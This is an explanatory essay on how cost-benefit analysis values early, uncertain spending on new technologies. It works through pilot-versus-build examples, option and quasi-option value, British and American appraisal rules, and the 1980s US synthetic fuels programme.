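# Valuing early spending on uncertain technologies in cost-benefit analysis

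## How cost-benefit analysis counts an early and uncertain cost

Cost-benefit analysis is a method for deciding whether a project is worth what it costs. An analyst lists what the project would use up and what it would bring about, puts a money value on as many of those effects as possible, and compares the two totals. Governments apply it to roads, flood defences, regulations and research programmes. It is easiest to apply when the project resembles earlier ones, because analysts can take their figures from the records of those projects. It is harder to apply to a technology that nobody has yet made to work, because the cost comes early and is more or less certain, while the benefit comes late and may not come at all.

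Governments, firms and charities often pay for technologies before anyone knows what they will cost or whether they will work. They have done so with synthetic fuel plants, solar panels and vaccines, and the same kind of decision now arises over research into the safety of artificial intelligence. Some of the money buys nothing useful. Critics call it wasted, and defenders answer that some failures are unavoidable in getting the successes. Which of them is right in a given case depends on how one counts an uncertain benefit and the chance to change course later, and cost-benefit analysis has fairly exact rules for both.

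### Time, chance and lives

The basic quantity is net present value: the sum of a project's benefits minus its costs, with later amounts discounted to today's value. If B and C stand for the benefits and costs in year t, and r for the annual discount rate, then

NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Analysts discount future costs and benefits because people generally prefer to have good things sooner, and because people in the future are expected to be richer, so an extra pound will mean less to them. Discounting is separate from inflation, which the analyst removes beforehand.

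*The Green Book (2026)* sets the UK government's discount rate at 3.5 per cent a year for the first 30 years, 3 per cent from then to year 75, and 2.5 per cent afterwards. It is the manual on appraisal (the assessment of a proposal before anyone approves it) that departments must follow when they propose significant spending. At these rates, a £1,000 benefit counts as £842 today if it arrives in year 5 and roughly £147 if it arrives in year 60. An early cost is barely discounted while a late benefit is discounted heavily, so the choice of rate matters more for research than for most other things a government buys.

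The discount rate depends partly on a forecast of consumption growth. The 2003 edition of the manual assumed that consumption per head would grow by 2 per cent a year, and HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* describes a range of plausible values. After stakeholders raised concerns about discounting during a 2025 review of the manual, the Treasury commissioned a separate, independent review of the subject. Its conclusions appeared on 30 June 2026 as HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026), alongside technical annexes and a formal response from the department. The rates above come from the February edition, which predates these conclusions. In August, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026) discussed the review's treatment of "social insurance" and connected it with policies that might transform a whole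 economy. Economists have long argued that a project has insurance value if its benefits are greatest when people are otherwise badly off, and that analysts should discount it less heavily for that reason. This presumably applies to some spending on safety and preparedness.

Cost-benefit analysis accounts for uncertainty by using expected value, the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A project with a one-in-five chance of returning 400, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 80. A funder would receive 80 per project on average over a long run of similar projects. Using expected value to judge a single project assumes that the funder is large enough to absorb the loss if it fails.

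For effects on survival, analysts use the value of a statistical life, which is the money value officials place on preventing one expected death, inferred from what people pay to reduce small risks. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is £2 million. This value applies to small risks spread over many people, not to what anybody would pay to save a known person in danger. Analysts can use it to compare the benefits of an uncertain vaccine with those of a road. A one-in-five chance of preventing 200 deaths amounts to 40 expected deaths prevented, or £80 million. British officials discount such effects on life and health at only 1.5 per cent because, the UK government says, an additional year of life, unlike an additional pound, does not lose value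 as people grow richer.

### A build, a pilot and a delay

In a simple example, a technology has a 0.2 probability of working. A full build costs 100, say in millions of pounds, and returns a present value of 400 if the technology works and nothing otherwise. The expected net value of building now is 0.2 × 400 − 100 = −20, so an analyst considering only that proposal will reject it.

Now suppose engineers first run a pilot that costs 10 and reveals whether the technology works. If it works, the government builds it and gains 300 on the build; otherwise, the government stops. This plan is worth 0.2 × 300 − 10 = 50, even though four times in five the 10 leads to no working technology. The pilot doesn't improve the technology or its odds, but the government now spends the 100 only when it will earn 400.

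A government might instead learn the answer for free by waiting, perhaps because another country is already running the trial. Waiting is then worth 0.2 × 300 = 60, before subtracting the cost of delay.

| Plan | Result if the technology works (0.2) | Result if it does not (0.8) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build now | 300 | −100 | −20 |
| Run the pilot, build only if it succeeds | 290 | −10 | 50 |
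| Wait for a free answer, build only if it is yes | 300 | 0 | 60, before the cost of delay |

The last two plans differ in value by 10, so the pilot is the better choice once delay costs more than that. If the only cost of delay is discounting at 3.5 per cent, a value of 60 falls to 50 after a little over five years. Waiting three years for a free answer is therefore better than paying for one today, but waiting eight years is worse. Delay usually costs more than discounting alone, because people go without the technology in the meantime. Waiting has no extra value if the answer will arrive only when somebody pays for the work.

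Real pilots are also sometimes wrong. Suppose this one is right nine times in ten, whether or not the technology works. The government will then sometimes build a technology that fails (probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, at a loss of 100) and sometimes pass over one that would have worked. The plan is worth 0.18 × 300 − 0.08 × 100 − 10 = 36. It remains worthwhile as long as the pilot's accuracy is above about 64 per cent.

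Two governments that agree on every fact about the technology could still disagree on whether to test it if they use different discount rates. If the 400 arrives 20 years after the build, its present value at the British rate is 201, and the pilot is worth about 10 instead of 50. At 7 per cent, a rate American agencies have long used, the present value is 103, so a successful build barely recovers its cost and the pilot is worth about −9.

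### Three names for the gain from learning

Option value is the extra value of being able to decide whether to expand, change or stop later, once decision makers know more. In the example, the best the government can do without a pilot or a delay is to leave the technology alone and get 0. With the pilot, it gets 50 after paying the pilot's cost of 10. Being able to decide after seeing the result is therefore worth 60 before that cost.

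The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding. Here it is also 60, and that is the most anyone should pay for a perfect pilot. The value is zero if no decision could change, even if the study would satisfy curiosity or make the government look careful. If the technology paid 150 even when it "failed", the government would want to build in either case, and it would spend 10 on a pilot whose finding it could not use. Masinter (2020), in *The Value of Information*, proposes using the concept to limit how much study American agencies should do under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires them to examine environmental effects before they act. Critics of that law have complained that it pushes agencies to produce too much information.

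Quasi-option value is the gain from delaying an irreversible step until expected information arrives. Economists take the idea from Arrow and Fisher and, separately, Henry, who all wrote about it in 1974 and were concerned with nature rather than technology. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on environmental appraisal, explains it with a forest that a government can preserve or clear for farming. The value of the crops is known, but the value of the forest may turn out to be high, for example if it holds useful genetic material, or low. Clearing is final, whereas preserving leaves both options open. In the chapter's numerical example, a government that waits and finds that the forest's value is high will keep it, for a total of 320 against 140 from clearing at that point. If the value is low, the government will clear the forest, for 140 against 60 from keeping it. Waiting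 lets it take the better course in each case, and in this example waiting is worth more than committing now to either.

Formally, the OECD defines quasi-option value as the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better of the two immediate commitments:

QOV = E(wait) − max[E(develop now), E(preserve for ever)]

If the technology replaces the forest, and the two commitments are "build now" and "never build", quasi-option value is 60 − max(−20, 0) = 60. This equals the value of information only because waiting costs nothing here. With a delay cost of 15, quasi-option value falls to 45, while the value of information stays at 60.

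If the probability of success in the example rises to 0.3, building now is worth 0.3 × 400 − 100 = 20, so the project passes the ordinary test of a positive net present value. But waiting for the free answer is worth 0.3 × 300 = 90, and running the pilot is worth 80. Quasi-option value is 70. A positive net present value is therefore not enough to justify an irreversible step when a better-informed decision is available later.

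The term "option value" has an older meaning that causes confusion. In 1964 Burton Weisbrod argued that people who may never visit a national park would pay to keep the possibility open, and environmental economists called that sum option value. The OECD gives the later technical definition as the difference between the most a person would pay now for an uncertain future benefit and the expected value of that benefit to them. This value depends on people's dislike of risk, can be negative, and can arise without anyone learning anything. The pilot's option value differs because it depends on the pilot teaching something, and it would exist even for a funder indifferent to risk.

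The argument also does not justify waiting in every case. The OECD considers the common claim that governments should postpone action on climate change because the science is improving. Money spent on cutting emissions is hard to recover, which is a reason to wait. But warming in the meantime is also hard to reverse, and the analyst has to include both in the decision tree. Likewise, delaying any spending against a harm keeps the money available but leaves less time before the harm arrives.

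It is rather unclear how large these values are in practice, as the evidence the OECD has collected is thin and points in different directions. Bulte and colleagues estimated in 2002 that quasi-option value justified keeping more of Costa Rica's tropical forest, but that it mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forest is worth to people abroad. In 2008, Corrigan and colleagues asked 158 people about cleaner water in Clear Lake, Iowa, and found that the compensation they required for committing now, rather than waiting a year to learn more, was over 75 per cent of their total willingness to pay. The second result comes from a small survey, and the UK government tells its officials to use survey answers only where they have no robust evidence from actual behaviour.

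### The fault of the all-or-nothing proposal

In this example, ordinary cost-benefit analysis accounts for the option without any special adjustment. Every figure in the table is an expected value, a sum of outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and the pilot is chosen under the ordinary rule of taking the plan with the highest expected value. The analyst who rejected the build at −20 did the arithmetic correctly but left two rows out of the table. The OECD makes the same point about its forest example, where the decision rule uses expected values throughout.

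The error is therefore in the list of options. Comparing only "build" with "do not build" assumes that the decision is made once and for all, and refining the probabilities does not correct that assumption. Livermore (2013) describes this error in American offshore oil drilling. Officials often frame a drilling decision as now or never, so their procedures mishandle the option to wait, even though its value can be large when prices, extraction costs and environmental damage are all uncertain. In that case, the error favours drilling too early. With an unproven technology, it can just as easily favour doing nothing, because the full build fails the test and the appraisal does not include a pilot as an option.

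The opposite mistake is to count the option twice. An analyst who has already valued the plan "pilot, then build if it succeeds" at 50 cannot add another 60 for flexibility, because the 50 already includes it. The OECD complains that quasi-option value often appears in the literature as one more component of an environmental asset's total value, when it is really a reminder to make the decision rationally. Some first steps carry no option at all. A funder who would go on to the full build whatever the pilot found has in effect committed to spending 110 from the start.

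### What British and American officials must do

The UK government gives its officials several rules that are relevant to such a proposal, and most fit the logic of the example well enough.

The appraisal must exclude sunk costs, which have already been incurred and can no longer be changed. If the government skipped the pilot and has spent 60 of the 100 when new evidence comes in, it only has to decide whether to spend the remaining 40. If the chance of success is now 0.05, the expected payoff is 20 and the government should stop. If it is 0.15, the expected payoff is 60 and the government should finish the project, even though it should never have started it. The appraisal must still count the value of selling the half-built plant or using it for something else.

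Optimism bias is the recorded tendency of appraisals to understate costs and delays and overstate benefits. Officials must correct for it explicitly from the outset by raising costs and timescales and lowering benefits, preferably by the average error in their own organisation's past forecasts. The correction reduces the value of a full build much more than that of a pilot. If all costs rise by half and the payoff falls by a quarter, the value of building now drops from −20 to −90, while the pilot, which now costs 15, is still worth 0.2 × (300 − 150) − 15 = 15. Enthusiasts may also exaggerate the probability of success, and an unproven technology will seldom have enough close predecessors to correct for that.

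The UK government sets a time horizon of 60 years for infrastructure and a standard 10 years for proposals outside its special categories. A ten-year horizon would badly distort the appraisal of most research. If the 400 arrives in year 20, the analyst records a cost of 100 and no benefit. The manual therefore lists research and development among the proposals that may have significant effects beyond 60 years, along with vaccination programmes, nuclear waste storage and measures against climate change. Officials are to agree a suitable period for these with the Treasury. Analysts count only costs and benefits to UK residents, which matters when early buyers in one country may lower the price for everyone, as with solar panels.

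Some benefits are unmonetisable, which means no one can credibly express them in money. National security is the UK government's usual example. Officials must still describe these benefits, and a proposal whose measured benefits fall short of its costs may offer value for money because of them. To avoid justifying any proposal this way, officials can work out a switching value, the figure at which the conclusion changes. Building now has a net value of −20, so an unmeasured benefit that arises only if the technology works would have to be worth 100 to bring that to zero. Officials then judge whether 100 is believable. Even if it is, the pilot remains the better plan, at 70.

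Tail risks, which are rare outcomes with extreme costs, need separate attention because the usual summaries hide them. British officials often report a P90 figure, the cost that only one project in ten exceeds. If there is a 1-in-50 chance of losing 10,000, the P90 loss and the most likely loss are both zero. But the expected loss is 200, so a measure that removes the risk for 100 is worth its cost. The UK government warns that P90 values and confidence intervals often fail to capture such risks, and asks officials to consider them "proportionately", which leaves much to their judgement.

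The UK government lists real options analysis among the advanced methods and recommends it for projects that are highly uncertain or hard to reverse after the first investment. It also cautions that the method typically requires probabilities for different scenarios and can introduce "spurious accuracy". The caution is fair, because the 0.2 in the example looks like a measurement but would be a guess for a new technology. Practitioners have raised a related worry about the more elaborate financial versions. According to *Real Options Analysis*, a critique of the main approaches, there is a good chance of choosing an unsuitable method or misapplying a suitable one, and making bad investments as a result.

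But the analyst who drops the options is still guessing the probability. Entering the 400 as a forecast assumes a probability of 1, and leaving it out as too speculative assumes 0. It is better to ask how wrong the guess would have to be to change the decision. Building now breaks even at a probability of 0.25, which is so close to the estimate of 0.2 that a decision on that plan would need a more precise estimate than anyone can give. The pilot breaks even at 10/300, or one in thirty. Experts who cannot agree on whether the chance is 15 or 30 per cent may well agree that it is higher than that. If they cannot, the calculation does not settle whether to run the pilot. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls the inability to quantify probabilities a major blind spot of the method, for which decision science has no agreed solution yet.

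The British process has a weakness at an earlier stage, when officials choose which options to appraise in detail. They first draw up a long list, which may include a pilot or a phased rollout, and must then drop any option that does not achieve the proposal's objectives. If the objective is "build the plant", a pilot that will probably end in a decision not to build does not achieve it, and officials could drop it before anyone has calculated its value. The UK government prefers objectives that describe outcomes rather than things to build, which helps, but it is more reliable to list the pilot and the build that would follow if the pilot succeeds as a single option.

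The American counterpart to these rules is Circular A-4, in which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, tells federal agencies how to analyse regulations. Its 2003 passage on real options is in one respect more definite than the British one. An agency can assign a benefit to the option to delay if some costs are irreversible and time will reduce uncertainty, either by itself or through an investment in gathering information. The agency should count that benefit as a cost of acting at once. In the example, building now scores −20 on its own and a further −60 for the lost option, and the total of −80 equals its shortfall against waiting. The passage also tells agencies to analyse the burdens of delay, including harm to health, safety and the environment. Legal Planet nonetheless finds OMB's guidance on uncertainty since 2003 vague, and perhaps behind the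 state of the art even when it was new.

That 2003 text is in force again. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* recounts that OMB issued a revised circular in November 2023, applied it to proposed rules from 1 March 2024, and then rescinded it and reinstated the 2003 text in February 2025. The White House list of memoranda dates the reversal to 12 February 2025 and, up to late June 2026, shows no later memorandum on the circular. In its draft of the revision, OMB observed that a regulation which preserves a natural resource today may keep later uses of it open, so acting can protect an option as well as destroy one. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* reproduces the passage.

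The reversal also brought back the older discount rates. The 2003 circular advised agencies to use both 7 and 3 per cent, according to the National Law Review. The 2023 text had dropped the 7 per cent rate and started from 2 per cent, declining over the very long term. If the payoff is 20 years away, the pilot is worth about 24 at 2 per cent, about 14 at 3 per cent and, as above, −9 at 7 per cent.

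Circular A-4 covers regulations, but a grant or loan for a new technology is a spending programme, which falls under Circular A-94. Two months later, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) likewise revoked the 2023 edition of that circular and restored the 1992 one. The American passage on real options therefore applies to technology funding only by analogy.

### Two senses of waste

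Arguments about public spending confuse two kinds of waste. Spending is waste after the fact if it turned out to yield nothing, whether or not it was a good choice when made. It is waste before the fact if it was a poor choice given what officials could have known at the time. The pilot fails four times in five, and the 10 spent on it is then waste after the fact only, because the pilot was still worth 50 when the government approved it.

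A wasteful decision can also turn out well. Suppose a minister skips the pilot, builds at once, and the technology works. The country is 300 better off, and the minister will probably be praised for boldness. The decision was still waste before the fact, because its expected value was −20 and a better plan, worth 50, was available.

A failed pilot saves the 100 that a full build would have lost only if the government would have built without the pilot. Defenders of failed pilots sometimes claim this saving when there was none. If the probability of success is 0.2, a sensible government would not have built anyway, so the pilot's failure saves nothing, and the 10 spent on it is justified only by the one-in-five chance of success. At a probability of 0.3, the government might well have built because the net present value was positive, in which case the failed pilot does prevent a loss of 100.

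A single outcome is weak evidence of whether spending was wasteful given what was known beforehand. If the estimated 0.2 chance of success was right, the pilot had a 0.8 chance of failing. If that estimate was wildly inflated and the true chance was 0.02, the pilot was a bad bet worth −4 and had a 0.98 chance of failing. Seeing the pilot fail should therefore raise an observer's odds that it was a bad bet by a factor of only about 1.2, while seeing it succeed should lower them by a factor of 10. Judging the decision itself requires examining what officials knew when they made it: the estimates, how far similar estimates had erred before, and which other plans they could have chosen.

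## Synthetic fuels in the United States: paying for research in stages

In 1980 the United States government had to choose between building a synthetic fuel industry and running a trial, as in the pilot example, but with tens of billions of dollars at stake. The 1973 Arab oil embargo and the Iranian revolution had made imported oil expensive and unreliable. The country had plenty of coal, and engineers knew how to turn it into liquid fuel, but they did not know what it would cost to do this in America on a large scale.

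Synthetic fuel, or synfuel, is oil or gas made from materials such as coal, tar sands or oil shale, a rock that gives off oil when heated. Germany had made fuel from coal during the Second World War, and South Africa was doing so in 1979, when Joskow and Pindyck reviewed the case for American subsidies in *Synthetic Fuels*. The estimates they had seen put unconventional energy at about twice the cost of conventional supplies. President Carter was then proposing to spend over $100 billion on it in ten years.

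### Half a million barrels a day

Congress passed the Energy Security Act on 30 June 1980. The act created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a partly federal body to give financial help to private companies willing to build plants. It also set goals for production capacity of 500,000 barrels of oil equivalent a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992 (Congressional Research Service, 1983). Congress wanted a "fast start", so it gave the Department of Energy over $5.5 billion for an interim programme while the Corporation was getting organised, according to the federal report *Unresolved issues resulting from changes in DOE's synthetic fuels commercialization programs*.

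The Corporation never came close to its goals. By February 1983 it had issued letters of intent to two groups of sponsors, one planning to get liquid fuel from tar sands and the other to turn peat into methanol. Neither would use coal. The Energy Bar Association's *Report of The Committee On Synthetic Fuels* (1984) describes how crude oil prices kept falling in 1983 while energy was abundant, which reduced the expected profits of synfuel ventures and weakened interest in the programme.

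In July 1984 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress, reported in *Synthetic Fuels Corporation's progress in aiding synthetic fuels development* that the Corporation had awarded two contracts for a combined 9,500 barrels a day, less than 2 per cent of the 1987 goal. The Corporation still planned to award up to $14.8 billion by early 1985 to about 12 projects with a total output of some 132,000 barrels a day. Few of the proposed projects survived, and only one of those still in negotiation at the time of Resources' *Synfuels* would have made liquid fuel from coal. The Corporation closed in 1986 without producing an oil-from-coal plant, according to Rudolph's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation* (2025).

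In hindsight, much of this effort was wasted when measured against the goals. It is harder to judge whether it was wasteful given what was known at the time, because that depends on which plan the government was following in 1980 and what else it could have done.

### Paying for one more look

In *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels* (1981), Weitzman, Newey and Rabin argued that the government should ask whether synfuels looked good enough to justify paying for another stage of research. They thought politicians were wrong to focus instead on the usual proposal, a crash programme that meant committing to build an industry of one or two million barrels a day by 1990.

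They begin with a project in two stages. The first costs K₁ and the second K₂, and the project pays a reward only if the government completes both. The reward has two parts, with averages R̄₁ and R̄₂. The first stage reveals the first part, which turns out to be higher than its average by σ₁ or lower by the same amount, with equal probability. The second stage reveals the other part, which varies by a smaller amount. A government that has to commit to both stages at once should refuse if

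R̄₁ + R̄₂ < K₁ + K₂

A government that can stop after the first stage will pay for the second only if the news is good. It therefore spends K₁ for certain but K₂ only half the time, and it should start if

−K₁ + ½(R̄₁ + R̄₂ + σ₁ − K₂) > 0

Suppose the average reward is 100, the stages cost 20 and 100, and σ₁ is 60. Committing to both stages is worth 100 − 120 = −20. If the government proceeds in stages, half the time it learns that the expected reward is 160, spends another 100 and gains 60. The other half of the time, the expected reward drops to 40 and the government stops. The staged plan is worth −20 + ½ × 60 = 10. It would lose money if σ₁ were less than 40, because the first stage would reveal too little to be worth its cost. The spread of the second part does not matter here, since the government learns about it too late to change its decision.

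Half the time, spending the first 20 produces no usable technology. Weitzman and his co-authors object to calling that money wasted, because the government would have had no reason to start if it could not stop early. The same logic applies to the pilot, except that here the first stage is part of the work itself.

### The rule for continuing or stopping

Real programmes have more than two stages. Roberts and Weitzman (1979), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, had already worked out when to stop one that a funder can review continuously. Let C be the expected cost of the research still to be done. Let μ be the current estimate of what the finished project will be worth, leaving out that research cost, and σ the standard deviation of the estimate, a measure of how far it could be wrong. The funder should continue if and only if

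C < E[Y | Y ≥ μ], where Y ~ N(0, σ²)

Y is a random quantity with a bell-shaped distribution around zero, and the right-hand side is the average of the values of Y that are at least μ. The formula rests on a proof and has no simple intuitive explanation, as Weitzman and his colleagues later admitted. For example, if the remaining research costs 10 and there is no uncertainty, the funder should continue only if the finished project is worth at least 10, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. With a standard deviation of 5, the lowest acceptable value falls to about 8. It becomes negative once the standard deviation exceeds 1.25 times the remaining cost. With a standard deviation of 20, the funder should continue even if the finished project is expected to lose about 10, before counting the cost of the research.

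Research towards a project that will probably lose money can still be worth paying for if the funder can stop after seeing the results. The expected value of the whole project includes every bad outcome at its full cost, as if the funder would build regardless of what the research found. A funder who can stop avoids most of those costs but still receives the full benefit of the good outcomes. Roberts and Weitzman compare this with a seismic test before drilling for oil. The test doesn't change how much oil is underground, but a company may be right to pay for it even if the average well in the area loses money, because it will drill only where the results are encouraging.

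The formula relies on two convenient assumptions. The first is that the possible values follow a normal distribution. The second is that uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost, so that when half the money is left to spend, half the standard deviation is left too. The authors accepted the second assumption partly because so little was known about how research reduces uncertainty, which is not a very strong reason.

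### What the rule implied for coal

Weitzman, Newey and Rabin applied this rule to coal using data from mid-1980. They found most arguments for government subsidies questionable, but they accepted one. The first company to build a large plant bears the cost of finding out whether such plants are profitable, and its competitors then learn the answer without paying for it. Companies may therefore not build the first plant even when the country would gain from it.

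They estimated that coal liquids would cost $44 a barrel. A plant producing 50,000 barrels a day would cost about $3 billion to build, or roughly $9 a barrel at a real interest rate of 5 per cent. Coal, operation and maintenance would add $25, for a total of $34. They added another $10 because they thought the engineering estimates described the best case. Oil cost $30 a barrel, so they expected coal liquids to cost $14 more. Published estimates for coal liquids ranged from $24 to $80 a barrel.

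The research programme would consist of three to five full-size plants, each using a different process, and would need about $10 billion in subsidies. Energy specialists said that one such plant would settle most of what anyone could learn about its process. The whole programme was assumed to remove uncertainty with a standard deviation of $10 per barrel from the cost estimate. If the results were good, an industry producing one million barrels a day could follow after ten years.

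With these figures, the rule gives a cutoff premium of $11, so the government should start the programme if it expects coal liquids to cost no more than $11 above the price of oil in 1990. An all-or-nothing test is far stricter. Spread over the future industry's output, the $10 billion comes to about $2.50 a barrel, so a full commitment would make sense only if coal liquids were at least that much cheaper than oil. At a premium of $11, the staged programme would break even, while an irrevocable commitment to the research and the industry would have an expected loss of about $53 billion in present value. The staged programme would be worth starting only because there would be roughly one chance in seven that the final cost estimate fell below the price of oil.

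The case for starting depended on whether the premium in 1990 would be as low as $11. If it stayed at $14, the government should not start. Weitzman and his colleagues noted that cost estimates for synfuels had been just above the price of oil for over 25 years and had even jumped when oil prices did. But if only the cost of coal, which they put at $12 of the $44, rose with the price of oil, a real increase in oil prices of more than 1.5 per cent a year would justify starting. If half the cost rose with oil, it would take 3.2 per cent a year. They considered such increases plausible and recommended going ahead, but said the programme would not be worth funding if oil prices were expected to stay flat.

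The recommendation also came with strict conditions for continuing. In the model, the cutoff falls steadily to zero as the government spends the money, because there is less left to learn. It is $5.50 after $5 billion has been spent and $2.75 after $7.5 billion. So the government should drop the programme if a plant goes badly wrong, but also if the estimates fail to improve for some time, even if nothing in particular has gone wrong.

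Joskow and Pindyck had reached the opposite conclusion two years earlier, largely because they thought there was less to find out. They considered the technologies already well understood, and their costs no more uncertain than those of many ventures that companies undertake without help. The calculation depends more on this disagreement than on any other. If the uncertainty that the programme could remove had a standard deviation of only $5 instead of $10, the cutoff would fall from $11 to about $2.50, and synfuels would fail the test at most of the oil prices that Weitzman and colleagues considered. They had inferred the $10 from published remarks and private conversations with specialists, so their recommendation was less certain than the exact figures suggest. Still, five of the nine combinations of subsidy and uncertainty they tried gave a cutoff of at least $11.

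Three to five plants would have produced between 150,000 and 250,000 barrels a day. By 1984 the Corporation had reduced its plans to about that size because it had failed to find enough projects, not because it wanted to learn in stages. By then the forecast of rising oil prices, on which the recommendation depended, also looked much weaker.

### Uncertainty that work resolves and uncertainty that time resolves

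Nobody had to build anything to learn the price of oil, unlike the cost of a coal plant. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, a working paper published as a journal article in 1993, showed why this difference matters. Technical uncertainty, such as how much labour and material a new kind of plant will need, is resolved only by working on the project. External uncertainty is resolved over time whether or not anyone invests. Pindyck mainly considers external uncertainty in the prices of labour and materials and in changes to regulations.

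Technical uncertainty is a reason to start. In one of his examples, a project pays $2.80 when finished. The first phase costs $1 and has an even chance of completing the project. Otherwise, a second phase costing $4 is needed. The expected cost is $3, so the project seems to lose $0.20. But the company can give up if the second phase is needed, which makes the plan worth −1 + 0.5 × 2.80 = $0.40. Waiting would not help, because the company can only find out whether it needs the second phase by carrying out the first.

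External uncertainty is a reason to wait. In a second example, a project pays $3.20 and costs $3 today, but next year the cost will be either $2 or $4, with equal probability. Investing now earns $0.20. A company that waits will invest only if the cost falls to $2, so its expected gain is 0.5 × $1.20 = $0.60. The $0.40 difference is quasi-option value.

Most projects involve both technical and external uncertainty, and external uncertainty tends to have the larger effect. Pindyck considers a project that takes several years to complete and is worth 10 when finished. With no uncertainty, a company should invest if the expected cost is below 8.93. Technical uncertainty equal to just under half the expected cost raises this limit to 10.69. External uncertainty that moves the cost by 20 per cent in a typical year lowers it to 4.95. With both, the limit is 5.90.

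Pindyck then applied the method to American nuclear power plants at the end of 1982, nearly four years after the accident at Three Mile Island. A kilowatt of finished capacity was worth about $2,000, and utilities expected it to cost $1,435 on average, both in 1985 dollars. Construction took around ten years, during which the money earned nothing. Using a survey of 50 to 60 plants, Pindyck estimated technical uncertainty from cost differences between similar plants and external uncertainty from year-to-year changes in average cost. The table gives the highest expected cost per kilowatt at which a utility should have invested.

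| Technical uncertainty (share of expected cost) | No external uncertainty | External uncertainty of 7 per cent a year | External uncertainty of 20 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,550 | $1,251 | $867 |
| 17 per cent | $1,609 | $1,260 | $871 |
| 46 per cent | $1,881 | $1,293 | $887 |

The average plant, at $1,435, passes every test in the first column but fails every test in the other two. Most of the external uncertainty came from changing regulations, so a utility could learn a good deal by waiting to see what regulators would require. With the higher external figure, Pindyck found that utilities should have halted even plants that were 40 per cent complete. He took this as support for some of the cancellations of the time, including two units in Virginia about 10 per cent complete and the Marble Hill plant in Indiana at 35 per cent. His result assumes that stopping costs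 nothing and that construction can resume later, both of which favour stopping. It also does not explain why another utility cancelled its Zimmer plant when it was over 90 per cent complete, unless the remaining work there was far more expensive than average.

The uncertainties about synfuels divide in a similar way.

| What nobody knew in 1980 | What would settle it | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
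| Construction cost, running cost and output of a full-size plant | Building and operating one | Technical |
| Pollution, demand for water, strain on nearby towns | Mostly operating a plant | Mostly technical |
| The prices of oil and coal in 1990 | Time | External |
| Future environmental standards and price controls | Government decisions | External to the plant, though the government could settle much of it |

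Joskow and Pindyck thought the last of these was the most serious. Companies feared that if oil became expensive and a shale plant succeeded, the government would cap the price of its product, leaving investors with all the losses and only part of the gains. A subsidised plant would not have shown whether the government would do this, but a credible promise not to control prices might have reassured companies at almost no cost. Environmental standards were less straightforward, because regulators might need to see a plant operate before they could write sensible rules, while companies wanted the rules before they would build. Even Joskow and Pindyck accepted that a first plant might deserve some public support for this reason, although they preferred that the government clarify its standards.

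Weitzman and his colleagues treated the oil price as given, so their $11 cutoff includes the benefit of learning about plants but not the benefit of waiting to learn about oil prices. Including the benefit of waiting would make the government more reluctant to commit to a whole industry, but not clearly more reluctant to build the first plants. An industry takes years to come on line, so a government that waits for a price shock before it starts learning about plants will get its fuel late. An earlier federal analysis, *Cost and Benefits of Alternative Programs*, counted this kind of flexibility among the expected benefits of a synfuels programme, along with better knowledge of the technology's costs and environmental effects.

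The sensible plan in 1980 was therefore probably to build a handful of plants, then wait to see how they performed and how the oil market developed before deciding whether to commit to an industry. The goals in the Energy Security Act worked against this plan because they were set in barrels per day, and a second plant using the same process adds as many barrels as the first but provides much less new information.

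### Programmes that nobody stops

All these calculations assume that the government will stop when it should. Cohen, Noll and Banks give reasons to doubt this in *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), a study of six federal programmes: a supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor (designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses), solar cells and synthetic fuels. A large project creates jobs and contracts in many congressional districts, which gives the members for those districts a reason to keep it going whatever the engineers find.

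In *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, Michaud interviewed Cohen, who co-wrote the book, in the year it came out. Cohen said that only the satellites had proved worthwhile in cost-benefit terms, though she also counted solar cells as a technical success. She called the other programmes failures because the government had learned that they would probably not work out and had not changed them, rather than because they had made no money. This happened in four of the six cases. Weitzman and colleagues apply the same standard, which treats a programme that ends early after bad news as a success of sorts.

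Her clearest example is the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee. When planners began the breeder programme in the 1960s, they expected electricity demand to grow quickly, uranium to be scarce and conventional reactors to keep selling. By about 1975, all three expectations had clearly failed. The government nevertheless spent another eight years trying to build a reactor nobody needed, while its estimated cost rose. To pay for it, the government cut back smaller-scale research on breeders, which reduced what it could learn about the technology.

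The earlier pilot, which costs 10 and has a 0.2 chance of leading to a gain of 300, can show how much this matters. Suppose that when it fails, the government builds anyway with probability q and loses 100. The plan is then worth

0.2 × 300 − 0.8 × q × 100 − 10 = 50 − 80q

If the government builds anyway after one failure in four, the pilot is worth 30 instead of 50. The value is negative once q exceeds 0.625, so a government that would build after more than 62.5% of failures should not run the pilot, even though the pilot's accuracy and cost are unchanged. If q is 1, the plan is worth −30, even less than building at once.

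Cohen's four cases out of six make it difficult to assume that q is close to zero. They are not an estimate of q, because the sample is small and was chosen from large and prominent programmes, which are the hardest to stop. A government that cannot stop a programme should go back to the all-or-nothing test. Weitzman and his colleagues agree that if a decision to fund is irrevocable, ordinary expected net value is the right measure. At the $11 premium, where their staged programme breaks even, the expected net value is a loss of $53 billion.

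When the government stops also matters. If it continues after every failure but cancels the build halfway through, it loses 50 each time instead of 100, and the pilot is still worth 10. Something like this seems to have happened with synfuels. The economist James Bennett, a critic of the Corporation, argued that its costs far outweighed its potential benefits but that actual losses were limited because the projects tended to fail quickly. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, quotes this argument with approval. The Corporation was slow to conclude that it should stop, since it planned to commit billions in 1984, after oil prices had already fallen. But it had signed few contracts by then, and it no longer existed two years later.

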